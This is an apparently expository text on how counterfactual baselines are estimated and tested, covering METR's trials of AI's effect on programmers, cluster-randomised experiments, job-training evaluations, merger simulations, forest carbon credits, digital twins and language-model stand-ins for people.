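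The research organisation METR tested such judgements against a measured effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether AI was allowed for that job. Because the list came before the toss, AI could not make a programmer look productive by splitting one job into three. The programmers finished 246 jobs:

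| Effect of allowing AI | Change in time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

The programmers judged their work fairly well in general. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. But they believed that AI had made them faster, when on average it had made them slower. Each programmer did each job only once, so nobody saw how long the same job would have taken under the other condition. After weeks of experience, their estimate of AI's effect had hardly changed.

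The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips had by chance allowed AI on somewhat harder jobs, and Becker and colleagues used the programmers' own forecasts to correct for that. They also warn against applying the result to other settings. These programmers knew their large, old projects intimately, and someone starting a new project might well have saved time. The evidence about people's estimates may apply more widely than the slowdown, because the missing outcome makes the judgement hard in every setting.

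Surveys are still common. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in the spring how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour. Building it by hand might have taken a week, but she would never have done that, so AI did not save her a week.

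METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. The earlier trial may have made them appropriately wary of their impressions, or it may have made them too wary. METR acknowledges that it can't tell which from the survey. It could check the public output of two of the seven respondents who gave the highest answers, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Checking whether a person's answers are consistent is little help, because someone can be consistently wrong about how a year without AI would have gone.

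### When people refuse the baseline

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat its trial with newer AI tools, using 57 programmers and more than 800 jobs. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, allowing AI seemed to reduce the time taken by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the apparent reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) published the figures in February and advised readers not to rely on them, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

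Some programmers declined to take part. Others joined but withheld certain jobs from the study. In METR's surveys, between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they did this, and one said he avoided jobs that would take him twenty hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

An invented programmer shows what this does to the estimate. She has ten jobs, and each would take her ten hours by hand:

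| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary jobs | 70 hours | 63 hours | 10% |
| Three jobs that suit AI | 30 hours | 6 hours | 80% |
| All ten | 100 hours | 69 hours | 31% |

If she submits all ten jobs, the trial will show that AI saves 31% of her time, apart from chance variation. If she withholds the three she can't bear to do by hand, it will show 10%. The coin toss is still fair and the 10% is correct for the other seven jobs, but anyone who reads it as the effect on all her work will underestimate the saving by a factor of three. METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate the speed-up.

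Dropping jobs *after* the coin toss does more damage than withholding them beforehand, which only narrows the range of jobs the result covers. One programmer in the new trial finished none of the jobs for which the coin had ruled out AI. If others dropped only the longest jobs they had to do without AI, the shorter ones would remain, and working by hand would look quicker than it is. The randomisation would have failed, and the result would be wrong even for the jobs that people had submitted.

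Both problems can grow as AI improves, because the people and jobs that would benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing from the experiment. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to accept random assignment. METR also considered assigning each programmer to work either with AI or without it for the whole experiment. Programmers would then have less reason to be selective about which jobs they included, but more reason not to join, since they might have to do all the work without AI.

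Another solution is to use an older model as the baseline instead of no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active work to make a program for training a language model run faster. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

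Comparing a newer model with an older one avoids the worst of the selection bias, because people are willing to work with either. But it doesn't measure how either group would have done with no AI. In principle, a chain of such trials could lead back to a model so weak that it hardly matters, but the errors would compound from trial to trial, and one fixed job would have to represent a great many others. "The same job without AI" may also be becoming a poor description of what would have happened, since a programmer who lost AI tomorrow might take on different work rather than do the same job by hand.

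### Randomising the share

A trial that randomises individual jobs also misses the delays that AI use can cause for other people. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports on a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, which found that programmers produced 30% more code with AI, but that the amount of completed software did not rise significantly. The time colleagues took to review and merge a piece of work rose from about 7 days to 10.5. One programmer who starts using AI adds little to the reviewers' queue, but when many do, the queue grows and delays people who don't use AI too. Becker and colleagues measured the time programmers themselves spent on a job, which would not include this wait.

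The same difficulty arose with the two bakeries on one street, where each loan took customers from the neighbour. There, an investigator could compare bakeries by whether the neighbour got a loan. She couldn't make a similar comparison between cities with 200 bakeries each, because coin tosses would give loans to about half the bakeries in every city. She would never see a city where nearly all or none of them had one.

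The remedy is to randomise twice. The experimenter draws a share *s* for each area, then draws that share of the people in it. Let T(s) be the average outcome of treated people in areas with share *s*, and U(s) the average outcome of untreated people there. Several comparisons then become possible:

- T(s) − U(s) is the gap between treated and untreated people in the same kind of area, which is all that an ordinary trial shows.
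- U(s) − U(0) is the *spillover*, the effect on people who got nothing, compared with areas where nobody got anything.
- T(1) − U(0) is the effect of treating everyone rather than no one.

On the streets with two bakeries, when only one loan was renewed, survival was 90% for the bakery that got the renewal and 30% for the other. When both loans or neither were renewed, survival was 60%. So when half the loans are renewed, the gap between bakeries with and without a renewal is 60 points. The spillover is a loss of 30 points, because a bakery without a renewal has a 30% survival rate if the other bakery's loan is renewed and 60% if it isn't. Renewing every loan has zero effect on survival compared with renewing none.

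Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. The programme's clients might only have been taking jobs that other people would otherwise have got, which economists call *displacement*. For each of 235 local labour markets, the researchers randomly set the proportion of eligible job seekers who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which individuals would receive the offer.

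After eight months, unemployed people randomly assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those who were not. In an ordinary trial, this would have looked like a success. But the gain did not last, and Crépon and colleagues found that it had come partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. Displacement was worse where jobs were scarce and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

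Spillovers can also be beneficial. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied a randomised experiment across 653 villages in rural Kenya, in which more than 10,500 poor households received one-off payments of about $1,000. The payments came to over 15% of the local economy's annual output, large enough to make any wider effects detectable. Recipients consumed and owned more, households and firms that had received nothing also gained substantially, and prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out raised local output by about $2.50.

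In France, comparing clients with the people they were competing against would have overstated the programme's benefit. In Kenya, comparing recipients with their neighbours would have understated the benefit of the payments, because the neighbours were better off too. It would have been hard to guess the direction of the error, let alone its size, from a trial on individuals.

Such experiments are expensive, partly because the sample size that matters is the number of areas rather than the number of people. The French experiment covered only 235 labour markets, and only those randomly assigned to treat 100% of job seekers provide evidence about treating everyone in a market. The areas must also be reasonably separate. If people from a town with no programme commute to one where half the job seekers get help, the displacement affects the comparison group too, and U(0) no longer measures outcomes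 without the programme.

### Where there is only one

However well the areas are separated, they share a country. Suppose a bakery's prospects depend on its own loan, on the share of bakeries in its town that have loans, and on the share in the whole country:

outcome = a + b × own loan + c × town share + d × national share

The last term might represent an effect that works through a flour wholesaler that sets one price for every town. Comparing bakeries within a town gives *b*, and comparing towns with different shares gives *c*. But the national share is the same for every bakery in the experiment, including those in towns with no loans, so its effect cancels out of every comparison. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a large *d* from a *d* of zero. If a bank's software decides loans across the whole country, *d* may account for the largest part of the software's effect.

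The experiment in Kenyan villages leaves a similar gap. It shows what happens when a lot of money arrives in some places, but a government that paid every household in the country would have to raise the money through taxes or borrowing, which would have effects of their own. People might also expect the payments to continue, which, as Lucas warned, could change how they spend them.

An investigator with a single economy could switch a policy on and off and compare the months with and without it. This works for effects that appear quickly and then vanish, such as how a website's visitors respond to a new layout, but not for loans, because a bakery that closes in March stays closed when the policy changes in April. People would also learn that the policy comes and goes, and a landlord might treat a renewal that could lapse next month differently from one he could count on.

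Sometimes the response that matters comes from one particular body. For example, we might ask whether the legislature would have passed a stricter law if an AI company had delayed its product, or whether the company's main rival would have released its own product anyway. The company could toss a coin to decide on the delay, but this would produce only one outcome under one action. Holland's fundamental problem applies here as it did to the fourth-grader, because we can't observe how the same legislature or rival would have responded to the other action.

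Adding similar bodies to the sample is of limited help. A study could include all fifty US state legislatures, but they copy each other's bills and wait to see what Congress does, so one state's outcome depends on what happens in the others. The result would also be an average across states, when the question is about one state. A study of rival AI companies would have only a handful of firms, each watching the others.

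Claims about what AI has done for a single company face the same obstacle, because there is no copy of the company working without AI to compare it with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to rely on evidence from inside the firm, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative.

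## Modelled baselines compared with better evidence

Without a randomised trial, investigators have to model what would have happened, and they seldom find out how accurate their model was. In a few fields, researchers have been able to check. The strongest check is a randomised trial of the same programme. Researchers can also compare a forecast with an observed result, for example when a modelled merger goes ahead. Often, though, they can only compare one modelled baseline with another. A large gap then shows that at least one baseline is wrong, but not which one.

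### Job training without the control group

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered temporary jobs to Americans with very poor prospects, such as long-term welfare recipients, former drug addicts and former offenders. A lottery decided which qualified applicants got in. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used the programme to test economists' methods. Comparing the trainees with the applicants the lottery had turned away showed that the programme raised women's yearly earnings by $851 and men's by $886. LaLonde then replaced this control group with comparison groups from national surveys and adjusted for the differences between them and the trainees, as an economist without a trial would have done.

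The differences were large. In 1975, before the programme, the male trainees earned about $3,100 a year, while the men in one of the surveys earned about $19,000. The estimated effect on men's earnings depended heavily on the comparison group and the method:

| Method | Against applicants turned away by lottery | Against 2,493 household heads in a survey | Against 15,992 men in another survey |
|---|---|---|---|
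| Difference in earnings after the programme | +$886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| The same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | +$798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | +$847 | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Adjusted for earlier earnings and everything else on record | +$662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the comparison uses the lottery's control group, but when it used the surveys, even the most thorough adjustment gave estimates from −$1,228 to +$1,466 across six comparison groups. The trial's estimate for men was uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly −$50 to $1,800, so some of the survey estimates may have been about right, but an economist who had only the surveys could not have told which ones.

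The usual safeguard is a *placebo test*, which applies the method to an outcome that the programme can't have affected, such as earnings before it began. An apparent effect there means something is wrong. One of LaLonde's comparison groups, 118 women on welfare drawn from a survey, passed easily. They had earned $937 in 1975, compared with $877 for the women in the lottery's control group. But by 1979 the control group was earning $3,819 and the survey group only $1,602. With the survey group as the baseline, the programme seemed to raise earnings by about $3,000, three and a half times the trial's result. The women in the control group had applied for a work programme, so they may have been readier to take a job, and they were also several years younger. Another comparison group failed the placebo test but gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the trial's result, so an economist relying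 on the test would have rejected the more accurate estimate.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied that economists could do much better by choosing comparison groups more carefully. They used the *propensity score*, the probability that a person with given characteristics is in the programme. They compared trainees with survey men who had similar scores, and discarded the other survey men. They also used only men whose 1974 earnings were known, which left 185 trainees. For this group the trial showed an effect of $1,794, and their estimates from the surveys came close to it.

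Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the comparison with a range of modern methods. Once they restricted the data to comparable men, the methods gave mostly similar estimates. With the larger survey, these estimates were also close to the trial's. With the other survey, every estimate was negative, while the trial's figure for the same kind of men was $306, though the estimates were too imprecise for the difference to be significant. Most estimates were also negative with LaLonde's original sample, which lacks 1974 earnings. Imbens and Xu think Dehejia and Wahba's success with one dataset may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

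Their placebo tests support that view. Every method estimated that the programme had sharply reduced earnings in 1975, before it began. Modern methods agree with one another because they all assume *unconfoundedness*, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining the programme is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. If this assumption is false, the methods can all give the same wrong answer.

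A correct average can also hide large errors about particular people. Imbens and Xu used the trial to estimate the average effect for men with each trainee's characteristics, and the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817. When they repeated this with the larger survey, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the overall average was almost right. More than a quarter of the trainees had negative estimates, which would mean the programme had harmed men like them.

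### Simulating a merger

Competition authorities have to decide whether to allow a merger before it happens, so they sometimes simulate prices with and without it. Leonard and Zona (2008) note that the same technique can also calculate damages in antitrust and patent cases. Suppose two bakeries on one street each sell 60 rolls a day at 50p a roll. A simulation of their merger has four steps.

1. *Estimate demand* from past sales. Say that each penny a bakery adds to its price loses it two sales, one of which goes to the other bakery.
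2. *Infer costs* from the prices. The analyst assumes that each bakery charges whatever earns it most, given the other's price. One more penny must then gain as much as it loses. It gains 60p on the 60 rolls and loses the profit on two, so the profit per roll is 30p and a roll costs 20p to make.
3. *Merge the owners.* One of the two lost sales now goes to a shop with the same owner. Another penny still gains 60p, but it loses the profit on only one roll, 30p, so it pays to raise prices.
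4. *Solve for the new prices.* If both shops add *x* pence, each sells 60 − *x* rolls at a profit of 30 + *x* pence. Raising prices stops paying when the two are equal, at *x* = 15. Rolls will cost 65p.

The second step depends on an assumption about how rivals behave. Suppose the two bakers have not been competing fully, and each gives the other's profits half the weight of its own. Raising the price by another penny then costs a baker the equivalent of the profit on one and a half rolls. The profit per roll must therefore be 40p and the cost 10p, and the same arithmetic gives a merged price of only 60p. Both versions fit the present prices and sales exactly, so choosing between them takes outside evidence, such as what a roll costs to make.

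In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Peters (2006) compared simulations of five American airline mergers from the 1980s with the prices that followed, and found that the standard method did not generally forecast them accurately. Peters then added post-merger data to the model, found that much of the error came from its assumption about how airlines compete, and concluded that simulations needed more flexible models of firms' conduct. In an earlier draft, which covered six mergers, Peters was more favourable to the method, finding that the change in ownership could explain a large part of the price changes and that costs or conduct explained most of the rest.

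A later test used a simulation that its authors had run before the outcome was known. Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, had advised the Swedish competition authority when GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) wanted to buy AstraZeneca Tika (AZT). The two were the only companies selling paracetamol without prescription in Sweden. The authority allowed the merger in April 2009, and paracetamol prices jumped within about a month. This is how the main forecast compares with price changes between the two years before the merger and the two years after it:

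| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol (both merging firms) | +34% | +42% |
| AZT, the larger firm | +21% | +43% |
| GSK, the smaller firm | +60% | +46% |
| Competing aspirin products | +0.8% | +11% |
| Competing ibuprofen products | +0.7% | +0.1% |

The model forecast the merging firms' average price well, but partly because it predicted too small a rise for one firm and too large a rise for the other, and these errors offset each other. It also assumed that rivals would barely react, whereas the price of aspirin rose noticeably. In their published 2016 version, Björnerstedt and Verboven consider higher costs and partial collusion as explanations. A variant of the original model in which all the firms partly coordinated their prices predicted a larger price rise for aspirin, but only 3%. That variant assumed the same degree of coordination before and after the merger, so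 it could not capture any increase in coordination caused by the merger.

The price after the merger was observed, but measuring the merger's *effect* requires comparing it with the price without the merger, which nobody observed. Around the same time, a Swedish regulator required smaller packs of both paracetamol and aspirin, which may have raised the price per tablet. The merger raised paracetamol's price by 42% if that price would otherwise have changed as ibuprofen's did, and by 29% if it would have changed as aspirin's did. The forecast of 34% lies between these estimates, so the data can't show whether it overstated or understated the effect.

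The 34% forecast was one of eight that Björnerstedt and Verboven had given the authority. The eight combined two models of demand, two assumptions about conduct, and cost savings of either zero or 25%. The predicted price changes ranged from −0.1% to +34%. Björnerstedt and Verboven considered the demand model behind the highest figure more plausible, partly because it implied costs closer to what the companies had reported. The authority wrote that the simulation showed no significant price increase, which was true only if the merger brought large savings. It also expected the coming end of the state pharmacy monopoly to attract new competitors, but few entered the market, and those that did entered late.

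Predictions about entry have been poorly supported elsewhere too. Li (2022), in *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers*, cites a description of the US Federal Trade Commission's internal conclusions about likely entry as lacking a "solid foundation" in the evidence. The other retrospective studies that Björnerstedt and Verboven review broadly found that simulations predicted the qualitative pattern correctly but the size of the price changes less accurately. That may be enough for an authority that only needs to know whether prices will rise, but a customer who claims a specific loss also needs to know by how much.

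### Credits for trees that would have fallen

Forest carbon credits are sold on the basis of a counterfactual claim. Each credit from a REDD+ project represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that the project is supposed to have kept out of the atmosphere. If a developer forecasts that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares without protection, and it loses 300, the developer claims credits for saving 700 hectares. With a forecast of 1,500 hectares, the developer could have claimed credits for 1,200, even though the forest lost the same amount.

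In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) compared such forecasts with deforestation on similar land outside the projects, in six countries. For each project, they looked for areas in the same country with similar terrain, tree cover and pressure from deforestation. They then weighted these areas so that together they matched the project area's record before the project began. Economists call this weighted combination a *synthetic control*. Its later deforestation serves as the baseline, so the baseline can reflect events, such as a change in crop prices, that a forecast would have missed.

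An earlier version of the study gives average results in hectares a year:

| | Deforestation expected by the projects without protection | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 3,661 | 686 |
| Colombia | 2,550 | 49 |
| Congo, Tanzania and Zambia | 2,700 | 412 |

None of these reductions was significant at the usual 5% level, although the one for Peru came closer and was significant in a second analysis with different control areas. Developers had expected 89 million credits by 2020 from the 18 projects with enough published information. According to the research centre CIFOR, the estimates in the final study imply that only 5.4 million of them, or 6.1%, represented real reductions. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation accounted for 68% of the credits. By November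 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

The 6.1% figure comes from comparing two baselines that nobody observed, whereas LaLonde's $886 was a measured result. Verra, which certifies the credits, makes this its central objection in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), arguing that West and colleagues treated their own baseline as the true one. Verra also objects that they drew control areas from 1,000 circles placed at random across each country, some of them hundreds of kilometres from the project and in a different kind of forest. Two projects had only one control area each. And since Verra requires land to be fully forested when a project starts, deforestation there has been close to zero, so an area under no threat could match the project's record as well as one that loggers were about to reach.

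West and colleagues had partly anticipated that last objection. They also compared running projects with sites where a project would start later. Developers had chosen both, so both should have faced the kind of threat that attracts a project. They found no significant reduction in this comparison either. Verra dismisses the additional analyses as a reshuffling of the same data. That is too harsh on this one, which replaces the random circles with land that developers picked. But the sample was small, so finding no significant effect doesn't show that there was none.

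The satellite data are a harder problem. West and colleagues argued that using the same data inside and outside the projects was reasonable because they were comparing the two. That defends the estimated reductions but not the 6.1%, which also depends on forecasts by developers who had measured deforestation differently. Permian Global's *Response to West et al. (2023)* objects to this mismatch and adds that the study never showed synthetic controls to be more accurate than the projects' own methods.

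In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023), Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues reported that the sets of control areas failed common tests in 24 of 30 cases, and that two calculation errors had made the share of real credits too low. Correcting the errors would raise the share by 62%, from 6.1% to about 10%. The failed tests matter more than the calculation errors, because neither percentage is reliable if the control areas are unsuitable. The group submitted its rebuttal to *Science* and, according to Donofrio's *Calls to retract paper claiming forest carbon credits are worthless* (2023), called for the study to be retracted or undergo major revision.

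Other researchers have found more benefit from the projects, though less than developers claimed. West and colleagues cite a 2022 study that estimated deforestation at 0.2% a year inside projects and 0.4% on matched land outside. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries and reached the conclusion in their title, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*. Their study addresses the complaint about the small sample better than the complaint about the method, because they also used synthetic controls. There is fairly strong evidence that many developers' baselines were too high, but the exact share of worthless credits remains uncertain.

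A fairer test would compare the methods on land without a project. A developer's method and a synthetic control could each predict deforestation there, and satellite images would show which prediction was closer. West and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they checked that their controls stayed close to each site's actual deforestation in the years just before its project began. A larger test could include land that was about to come under pressure from deforestation, where the two predictions are most likely to differ.

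### What makes a baseline more accurate

These fields differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove what makes a baseline accurate, but some of the errors have recognisable causes. Poor comparison groups caused the largest errors in the job-training data. In one of the surveys, the simple difference in earnings was off by more than $16,000, and most of that error disappeared once researchers compared trainees with similar men. Narrowing the comparison group can leave precision largely intact. Imbens and Xu calculate that discarding 99% of the survey men would, in the best case, increase the standard error by only about 30%. A longer earnings history also helps. They describe a study of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before the win and comfortably passed its placebo tests.

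The longer the period a comparison covers, the more other causes can affect the result. Swedish paracetamol prices jumped so soon after the merger that few other explanations fit, whereas the two-year averages also include the effects of changes to pharmacies. Forest baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, which is long enough for governments to change the rules. Brazil began a campaign against deforestation in 2004, and losses fell steeply over the next eight years. Developers who extrapolated from the years before 2004 credited their projects with reductions that the government had probably achieved. This is a simple case of Lucas's warning about using old data under a new policy. West and colleagues suggest updating baselines as deforestation on control land changes.

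The choice of modeller matters because every baseline leaves room for judgement. Andreas Kontoleon, a co-author of the forest study, described "perverse incentives to generate huge numbers of carbon credits" in AFP's *UN-backed deforestation carbon credits failing* (2023). He and his colleagues suggest that government agencies could set baselines for whole regions instead. Many of the study's critics also have an interest in the answer. Permian Global develops forest projects, and several of the rebuttal's writers work for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests. Their objections may still be right, and West himself used to develop and audit such projects.

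Even a modeller with no stake in the result can produce eight forecasts and leave an official to pick the convenient one. A bank accused of ruining a bakery by refusing it a loan would, like a developer, benefit from a pessimistic forecast, because the refusal would seem less harmful if the bakery would have struggled even with the loan. The bank's model would be more credible if the bank had committed to it before refusing the loan and someone else had tested it on firms whose loans the bank renewed.

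## Testing simulators of the world and of people

A simulator can model what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The bank's analysts set the loan to "renewed", run the program, and get a figure for the bakery's cash each week. Engineers call a simulator of a particular real process a *digital twin*, and they build twins of aircraft, factories, farms and patients to compare actions before taking one. A randomised trial is the best test of a twin, but most people who want to test one have only ordinary records of what somebody did and what followed.

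### What records can refute

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, work out what such records can establish. They call a twin *interventionally correct* if its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have if somebody took the same actions from the same starting state. This must hold for practically every starting state and every sequence of actions. If 60% of bakeries like this one would survive after a renewal, 60% of the simulated ones must survive too, but the twin need not predict what will happen to any particular bakery.

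Records alone can't show that a twin meets this standard. Suppose we change only the parts of the world that nobody saw. Every refused bakery still has the year it actually had, but some that would have survived with a loan would now have closed despite it. The records are the same as before, yet the survival rate under renewal is lower. A twin can match at most one of these two worlds, and no number of records shows which one is real. The theorem is that this problem arises for any sequence of actions that some people in the records did not follow. Cornish and colleagues point out that this is another form of Holland's fundamental problem, which is well known to statisticians but less so to people who build twins.

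They illustrate the danger with a twin of a car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers who know their pads are old brake gently, and the records do not mention the pads, so hard braking always seems to work in the data. A twin that simulates only cars with new pads would match the records well, and a better twin, which allows for old pads, would seem less accurate.

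Certification becomes possible with further assumptions. The data determine the response to each action if a coin toss chose each action, or if people chose using only information in the records. The same is true if the recorded state and the action completely determine what happens next, an assumption that may be reasonable for some machinery but rarely is for patients and businesses.

Cornish and colleagues therefore try to refute the twin instead, an approach they borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper. They look for statements that must be true if the twin is correct, then try to show from the data that some are false. Each false statement reveals a specific fault in the twin, but the twin may still be wrong even if they find none.

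The statements come from bounds that the econometrician Charles Manski published in 1990. For example, the bank's records do not show how the refused bakeries would have done with a loan, so they only narrow the survival rate under a policy of renewing every loan to between 45% and 95%. A twin that estimates 40% is therefore wrong, however the bank chose its borrowers. An estimate of 60% passes the test but could still be wrong, because the true rate could be 50% or 90%.

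The width of Manski's range equals the share of cases that did not get the action, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. This makes the bounds nearly useless for long sequences of actions, because few people in the records will have followed any one sequence exactly. The bounds would be narrower for a group of cases in which the sequence is common, but it can be impossible to tell which cases belong in that group. For example, the bank might nearly always renew a loan a second time if the bakery made a profit after the first renewal. A bakery that was refused the first renewal belongs in this group only if it would have made a profit with the loan, and nobody knows whether it would have.

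Cornish and colleagues solve this by keeping every case that fitted the group up to the moment when its actions departed from the sequence, and then assuming the worst or the best about it. Invented figures for a hundred bakeries show how this works. The sequence is a renewal in January and another in July, and the group is bakeries that would be in profit by July:

| | Bakeries | Open at the end of the year |
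|---|---|---|
| Refused in January | 10 | does not matter |
| Renewed in January, in profit, renewed in July | 45 | 42 |
| Renewed in January, in profit, refused in July | 5 | does not matter |
| Renewed in January, not in profit, renewed in July | 5 | 3 |
| Renewed in January, not in profit, refused in July | 35 | does not matter |

Manski's original method uses all 100 bakeries. Fifty got both loans and 45 of those survived, so the survival rate with two loans is between 45% and 95%. The new method drops the 40 bakeries that had a loan and were not in profit. Of the 60 that remain, 42 got both loans and survived, and 15 did not get both loans, so the survival rate for the profitable group is between 42/60 (70%) and 57/60 (95%). Some of the 10 refused in January may not belong in the group, but including them can only make the range too wide. A twin that gave profitable bakeries a 60% chance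 of survival would now fail the test.

Nobody can improve on these bounds without more assumptions. Cornish and colleagues also prove that the bounds work only for groups. If the measurements are continuous, like blood pressure, no informative bound exists for cases that would have one exact value after the first action.

### A simulator of sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source program that simulates the human body. Its developers had checked it against the medical literature and the opinions of specialists. The new test used hospital records from the first four hours of 11,677 intensive-care patients' stays. The patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors treat with intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped the doses of these into 25 possible combinations for each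 hour, which makes 390,625 possible four-hour treatments.

The team used 583 of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. Each hypothesis concerned the average of one measurement, such as heart rate or skin temperature, in one group of patients after one sequence of treatments. There were 721 such combinations, and each had two hypotheses, one that the twin's average was no lower than the lower bound and one that it was no higher than the upper bound. This gave 1,442 hypotheses. The team then ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting each run from a real patient's condition. They set the threshold for rejection so that the chance of any false rejection among the 1,442 was at most 5%.

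Pulse failed on ten of the 14 measurements. The tests rejected 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood, 21 of 94 about sodium, 13 of 94 about potassium and 10 of 86 about skin temperature. Manski's original bounds led to far fewer rejections, with only one in 46 for chloride. The errors on each measurement also went in a consistent direction, with values too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. Developers could use these results to decide what to repair first, and doctors to decide which outputs to distrust.

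Comparing the simulated patients directly with the real ones would have misled the researchers. In one pair of cases, they looked at bicarbonate in the blood under two treatments. Pulse looked more accurate for the second treatment, because its simulated average was closer to the average of the patients who had received it. But the bounds refuted Pulse for the second treatment within the first hour and never refuted it for the first. Patients who receive a treatment differ from those who don't, so even a perfect simulator would often disagree with their average. The bounds allow for the largest disagreement this difference could cause, which depends on how many patients were treated differently.

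Passing the tests is weak evidence that a twin is accurate. The tests did not reject most of the hypotheses, but wide bounds or small groups could explain many of those results. The researchers also had to cap each measurement to get finite bounds, moving values in the top or bottom fifth to the nearest edge of the middle range. A twin could therefore be badly wrong about extreme values, which may matter most to a patient, without failing a test.

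The method assumes that conditions stay the same once people start using the twin. The hospital's records date from 2001 to 2012, and a change in treatment or in the kind of patient admitted could make a good twin bad, or the reverse. Human bodies don't change because a hospital buys a simulator, but landlords and lenders may change their behaviour once a bank starts making decisions with one. Records from before that point could make even an otherwise sound test misleading. The method also treats each case as separate from the others, which suits patients better than two bakeries that compete for the same customers.

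Even a twin that fully met the definition might be wrong about the bakery owner. Interventional correctness concerns everyone who starts in a given recorded state, but the owner belongs to the smaller group that the bank chose to refuse, perhaps because its loan officer noticed something and never wrote it down. Cornish and colleagues discuss this problem for twins that take in new data as they run. A twin that predicts correctly when it chooses the actions itself can still be wrong when a person who knew more chose the earlier ones.

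### Stand-ins for people

Pulse can draw on known physiology, but no comparable equations predict how a landlord will react on hearing that a tenant has lost her loan. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to simulate people. Some give the model a description of a person, an interview transcript or a list of the person's earlier answers, and ask how that person would respond to something new. Others train the model further on records of many people's choices.

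The usual test compares the stand-in's answers with the person's own. In a large early study from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model matched people's answers to a long-running social survey 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the stand-in matches 68%, it scores 85%. This adjustment is sensible because people's inconsistency limits how well anything can predict their answers.

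A model can get a high score of this kind without being able to tell individuals apart. Suppose 90 of 100 landlords would hold the rent after a renewal. A program that always answers "hold" is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify the ten who would raise the rent, and one of those ten may own the bakery. A fair test would therefore also measure how much better the stand-in does than giving everybody the same answer. Similarly, a model that predicts the average result of an experiment can get the share of landlords who raise the rent exactly right in both groups without identifying which landlords they are.

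A simulated person can also give answers that nobody can check. An analyst can ask the simulated landlord what he would do after a refusal, restart the simulation, and ask what he would do after a renewal. This gives her both potential outcomes for the same simulated person, but the real landlord faces only one of the two situations. She could interview him about both, but his first answer might affect his second, and people don't always do what they say they would do with a late tenant.

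Real decisions by powerful people are a harder test than surveys. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, tested AI systems that search for evidence, read it and then give a probability. The test had 1,417 questions from October 2025, mostly about governments, courts, markets and diplomacy, all answered by the end of December. Each system could search only a frozen collection of web pages from before the answer was known. FutureSearch, the organisation behind the test, calls this *pastcasting*. The third edition of the test has 1,907 questions. Pastcasting fails if the model learned the answer in training, and Liptay and colleagues had to exclude one newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, for that reason.

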